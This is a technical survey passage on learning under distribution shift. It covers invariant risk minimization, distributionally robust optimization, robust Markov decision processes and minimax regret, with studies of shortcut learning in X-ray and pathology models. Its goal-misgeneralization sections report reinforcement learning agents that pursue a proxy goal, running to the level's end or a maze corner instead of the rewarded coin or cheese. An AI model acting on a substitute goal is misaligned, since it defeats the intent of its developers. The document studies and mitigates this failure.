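The solution that IRM prefers is the last one, and it does worse than guessing.

All the training means lie on one line, so each is an affine combination of any two others. Two kitchens with different lamp positions rule out every combination except those that weight the two features equally. Adding one kitchen off the line would have ruled out those too, which even 10,000 kitchens on the line cannot do. With a dimmer lamp and means of ±(0.5, 0.5), for example, the best weight for the sum would be 1 instead of 2. The dimmer kitchen does not need a light inside its cabinets, because brightness only has to vary. In the linear case, the learner then ignores brightness even at values far outside the training range.

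Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this kind of diversity. Their separation parameter γ is, in the simplest case, the largest difference between two environments in the mean of any one spurious feature. With γ = 0, the invariant features can be impossible to identify even from unlimited data. A large γ is not sufficient, though. With h at −0.5 and 0.5, each feature's mean moves by 1, so γ is 1, yet the sum never moves. Zhou and colleagues therefore also use the matrix

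F = Σ (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ, summed over all pairs of environments

whose smallest eigenvalue shows how much the environments vary in the direction where they vary least. In the lamp example it is zero, and further lamp positions leave it at zero.

Environments that lie close to the line but not on it cause a milder version of the problem. When the smallest eigenvalue is at least on the order of γ², the number of examples needed from each environment scales as 1/(Eγ²), so halving the differences between environments quadruples the data required from each. Zhou and colleagues also construct problems, with as few as two environments, in which the data identify the invariant feature and an exhaustive search would find it, but no fast algorithm can, assuming that a certain sparse-recovery problem is hard. These are worst-case problems, so they are little evidence of how often real data are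 this difficult.

### Requiring other kinds of variation

An image can have thousands of spurious features, but few developers have that many environments. Later methods need fewer environments because they rely on stronger assumptions about how the environments differ.

Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, replace IRM's difficult optimization with linear algebra. Their basic algorithm, ISR-Mean, computes the average input for one class in each environment. These averages differ only along spurious directions, so the algorithm removes the directions in which they differ and trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. It needs d_e + 1 environments but places no condition on the noise. It would fail in the lamp example, as IRM does, because the averages never differ along the sum.

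With k classes, each class supplies its own E − 1 differences between environments. If all these differences are linearly independent, they cover the d_e spurious features once k(E − 1) reaches d_e, so ISR-Multiclass needs only d_e/k + 1 environments, rounded up. For 100 spurious features and ten classes, that is 11 environments instead of 101. The saving depends on the classes' means moving independently. If a change in lighting darkens all ten classes of object by the same amount, they supply only one direction between them.

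ISR-Cov needs only two environments, however many spurious features there are, because it compares covariances instead of means. If the spurious features are noisier in one environment than in the other, subtracting one covariance matrix from the other cancels the invariant features and leaves only the spurious directions. In the lamp example, two kitchens would then be enough to reveal the sum, even though their means lie on the line. However, the noise must change in every spurious direction, because even ISR-Cov cannot distinguish a direction with the same mean and noise in both environments from an invariant one.

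Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, assume that each environment adds its own random disturbance to the covariances of the spurious features. Their algorithm finds the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances match across a small group of environments, discards the rest, and repeats the search with a fresh group. A spurious combination that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next. Each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious features, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d_e, the number of spurious features. Under the same assumption, both IRM and ordinary training can still fail with d_e or fewer environments.

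The gain comes from the disturbances being independent. If one simulator produced all the groups and gave some combination of features the same covariance in each, a match in the first group would recur in every later one. Chen and colleagues mention an even simpler algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, but call it extremely brittle because it relies on the exact form of their model.

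| Method | Environments needed | What must differ between environments |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | more than d_e | means, in every spurious direction |
| ISR-Mean | d_e + 1 | means, in every spurious direction |
| ISR-Multiclass | d_e/k + 1, rounded up | means, independently for each class |
| Iterative feature matching | on the order of log d_e | covariances, at random and independently |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | noise level, in every spurious direction |

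### Tests on constructed and real data

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) presents six small problems with known answers. Three are basic, and three are copies with the features mixed by a random rotation. By default, there are five invariant features, five spurious features and three environments. On a larger version of the regression problem above, IRMv1 came close to the ideal predictor, with a squared error of 0.20 in the first environment, against 0.05 for the ideal and 1.62 for ordinary training.

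On a classification problem much like Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, IRMv1 was wrong about half the time, although the ideal predictor made almost no errors. IRMv1 approached the ideal only with about six environments, one more than the number of spurious features. Wang and colleagues later tested both variants of their algorithm on the same problem, and both matched the ideal predictor once there were more than five environments. When they changed the problem so that the noise varied, one variant, ISR-Cov, matched the ideal predictor with two environments.

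Adding environments does not fix every failure. In a linear version of the cows and camels problem, IRMv1's error was between 42% and 50% with three environments, and as Aubin and colleagues added more environments, ordinary training did better than IRMv1. The signal from the animal is a hundredth the size of the signal from the background, so a model needs very large weights to use it, and gradient descent is slow to find them.

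A representation can also be invariant across the training environments but not across new ones. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, tested this by checking whether a simple classifier could tell which environment an image came from, given only the network's representation of it. IRM enforces a different kind of invariance, but many other methods aim for this one. In one experiment, each environment had its own random color code for each handwritten digit. Every method, including ordinary training, made the training environments indistinguishable. With all but one, new environments remained easy to tell apart, and the error there was usually above 80%. The exception penalizes any dependence of the representation on the environment. At nearly its strongest setting, its representation became invariant across the new environments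 too, and its error there fell to 9%.

Scans of lymph nodes from five hospitals gave a different result. The representations became harder to tell apart in the unseen hospitals as well, but they also became less useful for finding tumors there, and Galstyan and colleagues found no correlation between invariance and error. A network trained from scratch in the ordinary way had a 28.7% error on the test hospital. A different network, pretrained on general photographs and then frozen except for its final classifier, had a 7.7% error with ordinary training and 8.1% with IRM. The comparison is narrow, with only two unseen hospitals, but the features available to the classifier mattered far more in it than the invariance penalty did.

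Wang and colleagues had more success when they applied their algorithms to the features of trained networks. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds after training on photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water. ISR-Cov raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 62.9% to 82.5%. The two environments were photographs with water backgrounds and photographs with land backgrounds, so someone had already identified and labeled the spurious feature.

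### When two environments are enough

If thousands of spurious features really called for thousands of environments, IRM should almost never work with two. Yet Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, found that it often does. They gave three text-classification datasets a shortcut of each of three kinds:

- a word inserted according to the label
- a word inserted according to a hidden cause that also affects the label
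- a correlation produced by selecting which texts to keep

For the first and third kinds, the shortcut agreed with the label in 70% of examples in one training environment, 90% in the other, and none in the test set. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 percentage points. For book reviews with inserted words, it raised accuracy from 11.7% to 67.2%. On data where the shortcut still worked, IRM was 2 to 12 points less accurate than ordinary training.

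These results are consistent with the lower bound, which depends on how many spurious directions can change independently, not on the number of words or pixels. An inserted word may alter many of the 768 numbers that represent a text, but it alters them together, so there is in effect one spurious feature, fewer than the two environments. Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the gap between the environments. Even a small gap was often enough for IRM to begin discarding the shortcut, but with no gap it did no better than ordinary training, even though the shortcut still disagreed with the label in 15% of the texts.

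Natural features can vary together in the same way. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled biographies from pairs of professions so that gender matched the profession's stereotype 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. Many words in a biography reveal gender, but resampling changed the predictive value of all of them at once. On test data with the association reversed, invariant risk minimization (IRM) raised average accuracy over ten pairs from 43% to 79%. For attorneys and paralegals, the hardest pair, accuracy rose from 8% to only 47%.

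In each of these experiments, both environments and the test set came from the same corpus, and the experimenters chose which correlation would differ. Any other pattern in the corpus was equally strong in both environments, so nothing led IRM to discard it, and the test could not show whether the model relied on it. Environments not designed around a known shortcut have been less helpful. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work by Dranker and colleagues, who found little benefit from treating natural genres of text as environments, but more from building environments to differ in a known bias.

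IRM can work without the developer naming or labeling the shortcut, as long as the shortcut's strength differs between environments. Data from two hospitals that happen to use a scanner at different rates may reveal that a model relies on that scanner, even if no one suspected it. But in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model with d_e independent spurious features, two environments rule out only one direction, and IRM's constraint still allows the other d_e − 1. A robot trained in kitchens from two designers who pair colors and handles at different rates could learn to ignore cabinet color, but could still rely on a camera height that both designers share.

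## What robust optimization protects against

Invariance methods learn only from differences between the training environments. In *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO), the developer instead specifies which environments might occur, and training minimizes the loss in the worst of them. In principle, these can include kitchens with cameras at heights that no training kitchen had.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the general problem as

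minimize over models θ: max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ loss(θ) ]

Here 𝒬 is the *uncertainty set*, the set of data distributions that the model should handle. Ordinary training is the special case in which 𝒬 contains only the training distribution. If the worst expected loss over 𝒬 is 0.2, the model's expected loss is at most 0.2 in every environment in 𝒬. The bound does not apply to environments outside 𝒬.

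Making the uncertainty set very large can make a policy too cautious. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, give the example of a robot that must decide whether to look for a bowl in one of three cabinets. One cabinet is locked, and in real homes the bowl is always in one of the other two. A failed attempt reduces the robot's reward. If the uncertainty set allows the bowl to be in the locked cabinet, worst-case training gives weight to that possibility, and the robot learns to try less often than it should. Lanier and colleagues penalize the choice of any environment in which no policy could earn a required minimum return. This corrects a set that is too large, but it cannot add an environment that the developer left out.

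### Mixtures and extrapolations of the training environments

Sagawa and colleagues divide the training data into m groups and let 𝒬 contain every mixture of the groups, with non-negative weights that sum to one. This set is the *convex hull* of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The problem, known as group DRO, therefore reduces to minimizing the loss of the worst group. Group DRO protects against changes in how common each group is.

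*Risk extrapolation* enlarges this set by allowing negative weights. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, take the worst case over all weights λ_e that sum to one and are no smaller than some λ_min. If R_e is the loss in environment e, the worst case is

(1 − mλ_min) · max_e R_e + λ_min · Σ_e R_e

Suppose a model's error is 20% in one kitchen and 30% in another, and λ_min is −1. The worst weights are −1 and 2, which give a weighted error of 40%. In effect, this guards against the possibility that the difference between the two kitchens could continue in the same direction. As λ_min falls toward minus infinity, only equal losses are acceptable. Krueger and colleagues found it simpler and more stable to add a penalty on the variance of the losses. Either version may raise the loss in the easier environments.

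A test on colored digits shows the difference between the two sets. The task is to tell low digits from high ones. Color agrees with the right answer in 80% of examples in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. No mixture of 80% and 90% gives 10%, but a combination with weights 8 and −7 does (8 × 80 − 7 × 90 = 10). Group DRO scored 22.3% on the test and ordinary training 17.1%, while the two versions of risk extrapolation scored 66.1% and 68.7%. The best possible score without color is 75%. However, both versions of risk extrapolation used settings tuned on the test environment.

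Neither set would have helped the robot that must tell open cabinets from closed ones. In its training kitchens, the darkness of an open cabinet's two halves sums to 2 on average wherever the lamp is, but in homes with a light inside the cabinets it sums to −2. If the weights on the kitchens sum to one, the weighted average of the sum is

Σ λ_e · 2 = 2

whether or not some weights are negative.

### Larger shifts in directions already seen

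Anchor regression also extrapolates, but it works with shifts in the variables instead of weights on the environments. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, assume that the developer has recorded an *anchor*, a variable such as the laboratory or experimental batch that accounts for differences within the data. They split the error of a linear prediction into a part that the anchor predicts and a remainder, and weight the first part by a constant γ:

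minimize over coefficients b: E[ (remainder)² ] + γ · E[ (part predicted by the anchor)² ]

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that in a linear causal model the objective equals the worst expected squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts are in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training, and their squared size is at most γ times that in the training data.

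In their main example, the anchor A is +1 or −1, a hidden variable H affects both X and Y, and the task is to predict Y from X:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

H and both noise terms have variance 1. At deployment, a fixed shift t replaces A. The expected squared errors follow from these equations:

| Shift t | Ordinary least squares (b = 1.67) | Anchor regression, γ = 5 (b = 1.29) | True causal coefficient (b = 1) |
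|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

With γ = 5, anchor regression minimizes the worst error over all shifts up to √5 (about 2.2), although the training data contained only shifts of size 1. The causal coefficient is better for very large shifts in X, but it is less accurate when shifts are small and does not protect against shifts in H. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted H instead, the causal coefficient did worse than anchor regression at every size of shift.

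In the cabinet example, moving the lamp shifts the two features along (1, −1). Installing a light inside the cabinet changes their means from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), a shift of (−2, −2), which is perpendicular to the lamp's shifts. The limit on direction matters here because scaling up the lamp's movements by any γ leaves the sum of the means at 2, and the light changes that sum to −2.

### Balls around the training data

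Other methods do not need several environments. They take 𝒬 to be a ball, meaning all distributions within a given distance of the training distribution. The distance measure determines which kinds of shift the ball includes.

A *divergence ball* contains distributions Q that reweight the training examples but stay close to the training distribution P. Closeness is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of log(Q/P). In a closely related set, no example's weight can grow by more than a factor of 1/λ. The worst-case loss over that set is the average loss on the fraction λ of the data with the highest loss, as Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

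Weights on single examples can lower the average sum, unlike weights on whole kitchens. Because the features are noisy, a few open cabinets in the training kitchens happen to look light, and giving them more weight lowers the average. But lowering it from 2 to −2 would mean training on only the lightest 0.6% of open cabinets, which would be a handful of examples in a finite dataset.

A *Wasserstein ball* contains the distributions that result from moving the data by at most a set average distance, so it can include values that never occurred in training. With the lamp in the middle, the distance from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) is √8, or about 2.8, so a ball of that radius contains the home with lights inside the cabinets.

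It also contains kitchens in which the task is impossible. With the one reliable feature included, the class means are (1, 1, 1) for open cabinets and (−1, −1, −1) for closed ones. Moving each mean to the origin, a distance of only √3, or about 1.7, makes open and closed cabinets look the same. No rule is right more than half the time in such a kitchen, so a robust learner with a radius of 2.8 can do no better than guess.

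A smaller radius doesn't help either. The ball extends equally far in every direction, so it doesn't favor any feature over the others. The best linear rule weights all three equally, as ordinary training would, and is right only 28% of the time in the home with lights inside the cabinets. The table shows the same problem for the Kullback–Leibler ball.

| Uncertainty set | What may change | Does it contain the home with lights inside the cabinets? |
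|---|---|---|
| Group mixtures | how common each training kitchen is | no |
| Risk extrapolation | the same, with negative weights allowed | no |
| Anchor regression | the size of shifts seen in training | no |
| Kullback–Leibler ball | the weight of each example | from radius 4, but guessing is optimal from 1.5 |
| Wasserstein ball | the position of each example | from radius 2.8, but guessing is optimal from 1.7 |

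A developer could define a distance that treats changes in brightness as small and changes in the reliable feature as large. That would work, but it requires knowing that brightness is the unreliable feature. A developer who knows this and controls the simulator could vary the brightness instead.

### How these methods performed

Group DRO has worked well when someone knew the shortcut and the training data contained exceptions to it. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on three tasks:

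- telling waterbirds from landbirds, when most waterbirds appear over water
- recognizing blond hair in photographs of celebrities, when few of the blond people are men
- judging whether one sentence contradicts another, when words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction

They formed one group for each combination of label and misleading attribute, and measured accuracy on the worst group in the test data.

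| Task | Smallest training group | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 56 of 4,795 | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Hair color | 1,387 of 162,770 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Sentences | 1,521 of 206,175 | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO made little difference on two of the tasks until Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group. The worst-case and average objectives then have the same solutions, and the model still does badly on new data from the small groups. Stopping early, or penalizing large weights heavily, prevents a perfect fit, so the objective determines which groups the model fits best. With early stopping but no group DRO, accuracy on the worst group fell to 6.7% for birds and 25.0% for hair color. The gains in the last column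 came with a drop of 1 to 4 points in average accuracy compared with full ordinary training.

This result depended on the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land. In the kitchens where white cabinets always have bar handles, the group of white cabinets with knobs is empty and has no training loss, so group DRO cannot give it more weight.

Comparisons across many datasets were less encouraging. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced the DomainBed benchmark to compare, under equal conditions, methods for generalizing to new environments. Krueger and colleagues report that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no method that reliably outperformed ordinary training. When Krueger and colleagues ran risk extrapolation on four of the benchmark's datasets, the accuracies of risk extrapolation, invariant risk minimization and ordinary training were within 1.4 percentage points of one another on each dataset.

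One of the four was a version of the colored digits, on which all three methods scored about 52%. The two versions are not directly comparable, but a likely reason for the lost advantage is how the researchers chose settings such as the strength of the penalty. In DomainBed they used held-out data from the training environments, where color is a good guide, so this procedure favors models that use color.

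Invariant risk minimization succeeded in Grunenwald and colleagues' 2026 text experiments, but this does not contradict DomainBed's results. Grunenwald and colleagues designed their environments to differ in the shortcut's strength, whereas collections of natural images may not differ in whatever factor misleads the model.

### Uncertainty that several states share

A robot acts over many steps, so a small error about how the world responds can recur throughout a task. A *Markov decision process* describes a multi-step problem by its states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and the rewards. In a robust version, the transition probabilities can take any value in an uncertainty set, and the policy maximizes its worst-case return over that set.

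The most common sets are *rectangular*, which means that the probabilities for each state, or for each pair of state and action, can take their worst values independently of the others. Every handle in a kitchen could then be as slippery as the set allows. This makes computation easy, because an algorithm can find the worst case one state at a time. *Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) reports that Wiesemann and colleagues showed in 2013 that an optimal policy can be computed efficiently when the set is rectangular by state, but that the problem is NP-hard for general sets, so an efficient algorithm for them is unlikely to exist.

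Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, object that rectangular sets produce overcautious policies, because the parameters rarely all take their worst values at once. They limit the number of deviations from the expected parameters to a budget D. In one version, the decision-maker can see when a deviation occurs, which makes the optimal policy easy to compute. They tested this version in a 100-day simulation of a shop that orders stock and occasionally has a rush of customers. With a budget near the expected number of rushes, the policy did about as well as one computed from the true frequency of rushes. Policies designed for no rushes, or for one every day, did worse.

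Their justification for a small budget assumes that deviations are independent. If each of 100 states deviates with probability 5%, their bound implies at least a 99% chance that no more than 13 deviate. Suppose instead that all 100 states depend on one shared factor, such as the engine's contact model, which is wrong with probability 5%. The expected number of deviations is still five, but 5% of the time all 100 states deviate together. A policy with a budget of 13 is then unprotected five times as often as the bound allows.

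Goyal and Grand-Clément model shared factors explicitly. They write the transition probabilities for state s and action a as

P(s, a) = Σ_i u_i(s, a) · w_i

Each factor w_i is an unknown distribution over next states, and the known coefficients u_i(s, a) describe how much each action depends on it. Two handles made of the same metal might depend on the same factor, so the worst case could not include one slippery handle and one dry one.

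This coupling often does not make robust policies less cautious. Grand-Clément proves that if rewards do not depend on the next state, any policy that looks only at the current state has the same worst-case return as when each state and action has its own copy of the factors. The worst version of a factor is the one that leads to the least valuable next states, and it is the same for every state and action, so choosing a version separately for each would not lower the worst-case return. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends the model to problems where only some states share factors, and Grand-Clément's notes give a similar equivalence for these. A factor model can still make a policy less cautious in such problems, but only by narrowing the possibilities for each action considered on its own.

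Coupling does matter if rewards depend on the next state, but computing the worst-case return of even a fixed policy is then NP-hard in general. In Grand-Clément's example, a decision-maker is in one of two rooms, 1 and 2, and bets each period on whether it will stay there or move to the other. The reward is −1 for a wrong bet, 0 for a correct bet on staying, and 1 for a correct bet on moving. The next room is room 1 with an unknown probability p, regardless of the current room and the bet.

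If p could differ for each room and each bet, the worst case would make every bet lose, and any policy would earn −1 per period. With a single shared p, a policy without memory can guarantee −1/3 per period by betting on staying two-thirds of the time. Grand-Clément shows that memory improves on this. A policy can guarantee about −1/4 per period in the long run if it records which room comes up in one early period and from then on bets that this room is the likelier one.

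The better guarantee disappears if the rooms do not share p. Suppose the first room leads back to itself 90% of the time and the second always leads back to itself. Starting in the first room, the policy with memory usually estimates that the first room is likelier. It then ends up in the second room, where it bets on a move that never happens, and its expected long-run reward is −0.9 per period. The policy without memory still gets −1/3. Similarly, a robot trained on handles with identical friction could learn to test one and assume the rest are the same, which would be a mistake in a kitchen where friction varies between handles.

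Whether a factor stays fixed over time also matters. Grand-Clément shows that if a simulator redraws the transition probabilities independently at every step, the expected return depends only on their average. Redrawing a drawer's stickiness at each step would therefore train the robot for one average drawer. Domain randomization normally keeps the draw for a whole episode, so a policy with memory can learn how sticky the drawer is and adapt.

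### Training for the worst regret

Finding the exact worst case is impractical in large problems, so researchers often train a second network, the *adversary*, to search for it. Vinitsky and colleagues found that a single adversary is not enough. If it always pushes a walking robot from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and a wind from the south can knock it over. Training against a population of adversaries made the robots more robust. Vinitsky and colleagues note, however, that their adversaries only add to the robot's own actions, which cannot reproduce many other changes, such as large differences in mass or friction.

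An adversary that minimizes the robot's reward also has an incentive to choose impossible tasks. *Minimax regret* removes this incentive by comparing the policy with the best one for the same environment:

minimize over policies π: max over environments e of [ V*(e) − V(π, e) ]

The *regret* of policy π in environment e is V*(e) − V(π, e), where V(π, e) is the policy's expected return and V*(e) is the highest expected return any policy could achieve there. A maze with no path to the goal has zero regret for every policy, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. Lanier and colleagues point out that maximizing regret does not necessarily select the hardest solvable tasks, since regret is highest where better behavior would most increase the return.

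*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) applies this to training in which two goals almost always lead to the same behavior. A simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. A mouse that learns to go to the corner does well in training but ignores cheese anywhere else.

Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the training mazes and returns lie between 0 and 1. Always going to the corner then lowers the average return by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce a mouse that always goes there. But in the mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse's regret can be close to 1. An adversary that maximizes regret will choose those mazes until the mouse learns to look for the cheese, even if they were rare at first.

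Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy is within ε of the best possible worst-case regret, its expected return is within ε of optimal under every distribution over the specified mazes. The theorem assumes that the policy can see the whole maze, but a slightly modified bound holds if it can't. It also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare mazes. If the reward for reaching the cheese were wrong there, the adversary would strengthen the wrong behavior.

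The experiments used three tasks: the cheese in the corner, cheese that usually lies on a dish, and a maze with keys and chests. In the third task, keys were scarce in most training mazes but plentiful in the test mazes, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for themselves would collect too many. The researchers varied the share of training mazes that distinguish the two goals from 10% down to one in 100,000.

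Domain randomization produced mice with the wrong goal until this share reached about 10% in two of the tasks and 1% in the dish task. The regret-based methods usually needed a much smaller share. One method stores mazes on which the mouse had high regret and trains on them repeatedly, and a second also makes small edits to them. Both were reliable at 1% in the corner task. The editing method, when given the exact regret, worked in all three tasks at every share above zero.

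Exact regret can rarely be calculated, because that requires knowing the best possible return. A practical substitute for the best possible return is the highest return the mouse has achieved in the same maze. In the keys task, this estimate was too low in the rare mazes, because a mouse seldom did well there by chance. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than domain randomization. Better estimates of regret would address this failure.

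When training includes no separating mazes, the method that only stores mazes has none to repeat. The editing method also failed when its edits could not change a maze from one kind to the other, but it succeeded once Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could. Success therefore depends on the full set of environments that the generator and the edits can produce together.

A kitchen generator that can swap handles could produce white cabinets with knobs even if every original kitchen pairs white with bar handles. An adversary could then find these kitchens and use them often. But the team's simulator has no parameter for a light inside a cabinet, so an adversary limited to that simulator can't measure the robot's regret on the cabinet with a light or train on it, even though that regret might be very high.

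## Shortcuts learned when factors vary together in the data

The robot that chooses its grip by cabinet color is a made-up example, but researchers have found the same kind of shortcut in models trained to play a video game, read hospital X-rays or control robot arms. In each case, the training data varied in many ways, but two of the factors that mattered varied only together.

### A coin at the end of every level

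*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for measuring how well agents handle levels they have not seen. A program can generate as many levels as researchers want, each from a random seed. The character starts at the far left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*: the agent remains competent but acts as if it had a goal other than the one rewarded in training. As with the kitchens, testing on new levels from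 the same generator would not have revealed the problem.

The agents still collected many of the moved coins, mostly because the coins lay in their path. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%.

Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agents were pursuing instead. They made the wall at the end of the level permeable. Agents reached the wall 114 times, and each time they went through it and kept moving right. The agent's *critic*, a network that estimates future reward and guides the agent's training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the network that chooses the agent's actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the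 coin.

When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often, and a larger share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, a task like the one Abdel Sadek and colleagues later used to test minimax regret. As they spread the cheese over larger regions around one corner, the mouse performed better on fully random positions, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The number of exceptions needed therefore depends on the task.

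### Which of two paired features a learner follows

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it followed color over shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, some with one goal object and others with two in succession, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape influenced the agents' choices more than color did. In agents trained on two goals, preferences from the first stage often survived the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and left the agent with a weaker preference for the second goal's new features. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore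 change what the agent preferred.

Robots that follow written instructions also tend to rely on color. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six pretrained robot policies on data in which two parts of the instruction always went together. For example, the blue object might always be a star and the red one always a cup. They then told the robot to grasp the blue cup when the table held only a blue star and a red cup. In trials where a policy clearly followed one word or the other, it followed the color 59% to 79% of the time, depending on the policy. Across all the pairs they tested, the policies usually favored color most, followed by object type, position, verb and size. One of the six policies clearly did not follow this order.

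Such a ranking can help a developer guess which shortcut a similar policy will take. But the results of the two maze studies conflict, which suggests that it would be unwise to apply the ranking to a different network or training history.

### X-ray models that recognize the hospital

In medical data, the source of an image can become a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

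They measured accuracy by the *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. Random guessing gives 0.5. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana, which it had not trained on. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone would have scored 0.861. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the model scored only 0.805 and 0.733.

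Networks can easily tell which hospital an X-ray comes from. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do this correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture were a strong clue, but most regions of an image were enough by themselves to identify its source.

Zech and colleagues then varied the correlation directly. They drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and the sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

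| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the imbalance grew, the model scored higher on X-rays from its own hospitals and lower on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia. Pooling the full datasets did not clearly hurt performance there, since the pooled model scored 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for models trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone. The clearest problem was that the internal test greatly overstated the pooled model's performance.

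In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding training data from a second hospital can make a model worse. They compared training on one hospital with training on two, using four public X-ray collections and nine diagnostic labels. The test images came from both hospitals, so the added data should have made the training set more like the test set. They scored each model by its accuracy on the worst of four groups: patients with and without the condition at each hospital.

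Adding the second hospital lowered this score in 47 of 108 comparisons. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for patients whom a guess based on the hospital would classify correctly and fell for the others, as expected if the model was using the hospital as a shortcut. A network could identify which of the four hospitals an image came from with 73% accuracy, even from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels.

One remedy is to discard images until the condition is equally common at both hospitals. This improved 45 of the 47 models that adding the second hospital's data had harmed, but only 33 of those then did better than a model trained on one hospital. In the 61 cases where the second hospital's data had helped, balancing made 26 models worse, probably because it left less data for training.

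Large models pretrained on tissue images also encode which medical center the images came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten of these models on tissue from five medical centers and five cancer types. From one model's features, a simple classifier could identify the center with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. A model can encode the center without using it, so the paper also examined the errors of a classifier that labels each image by its nearest neighbors. For the same model, the closest neighbors with the wrong label came from the image's own center more than 95% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

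Later tests of more models gave similar results. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues examined 20 models and found none fully robust, even after standardizing stain colors and correcting the features for differences between centers. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that even in models that mostly group images by biology, the confounding factor dominates for some images.

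More varied data can still help if it is unlabeled. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that pretraining a network on unlabeled X-rays from two sites raised its AUC on a third site by about 0.095. Without labels, the network cannot learn to associate the site with the disease during pretraining. Also training the network to hide which site an X-ray came from did not reliably add to the gain.

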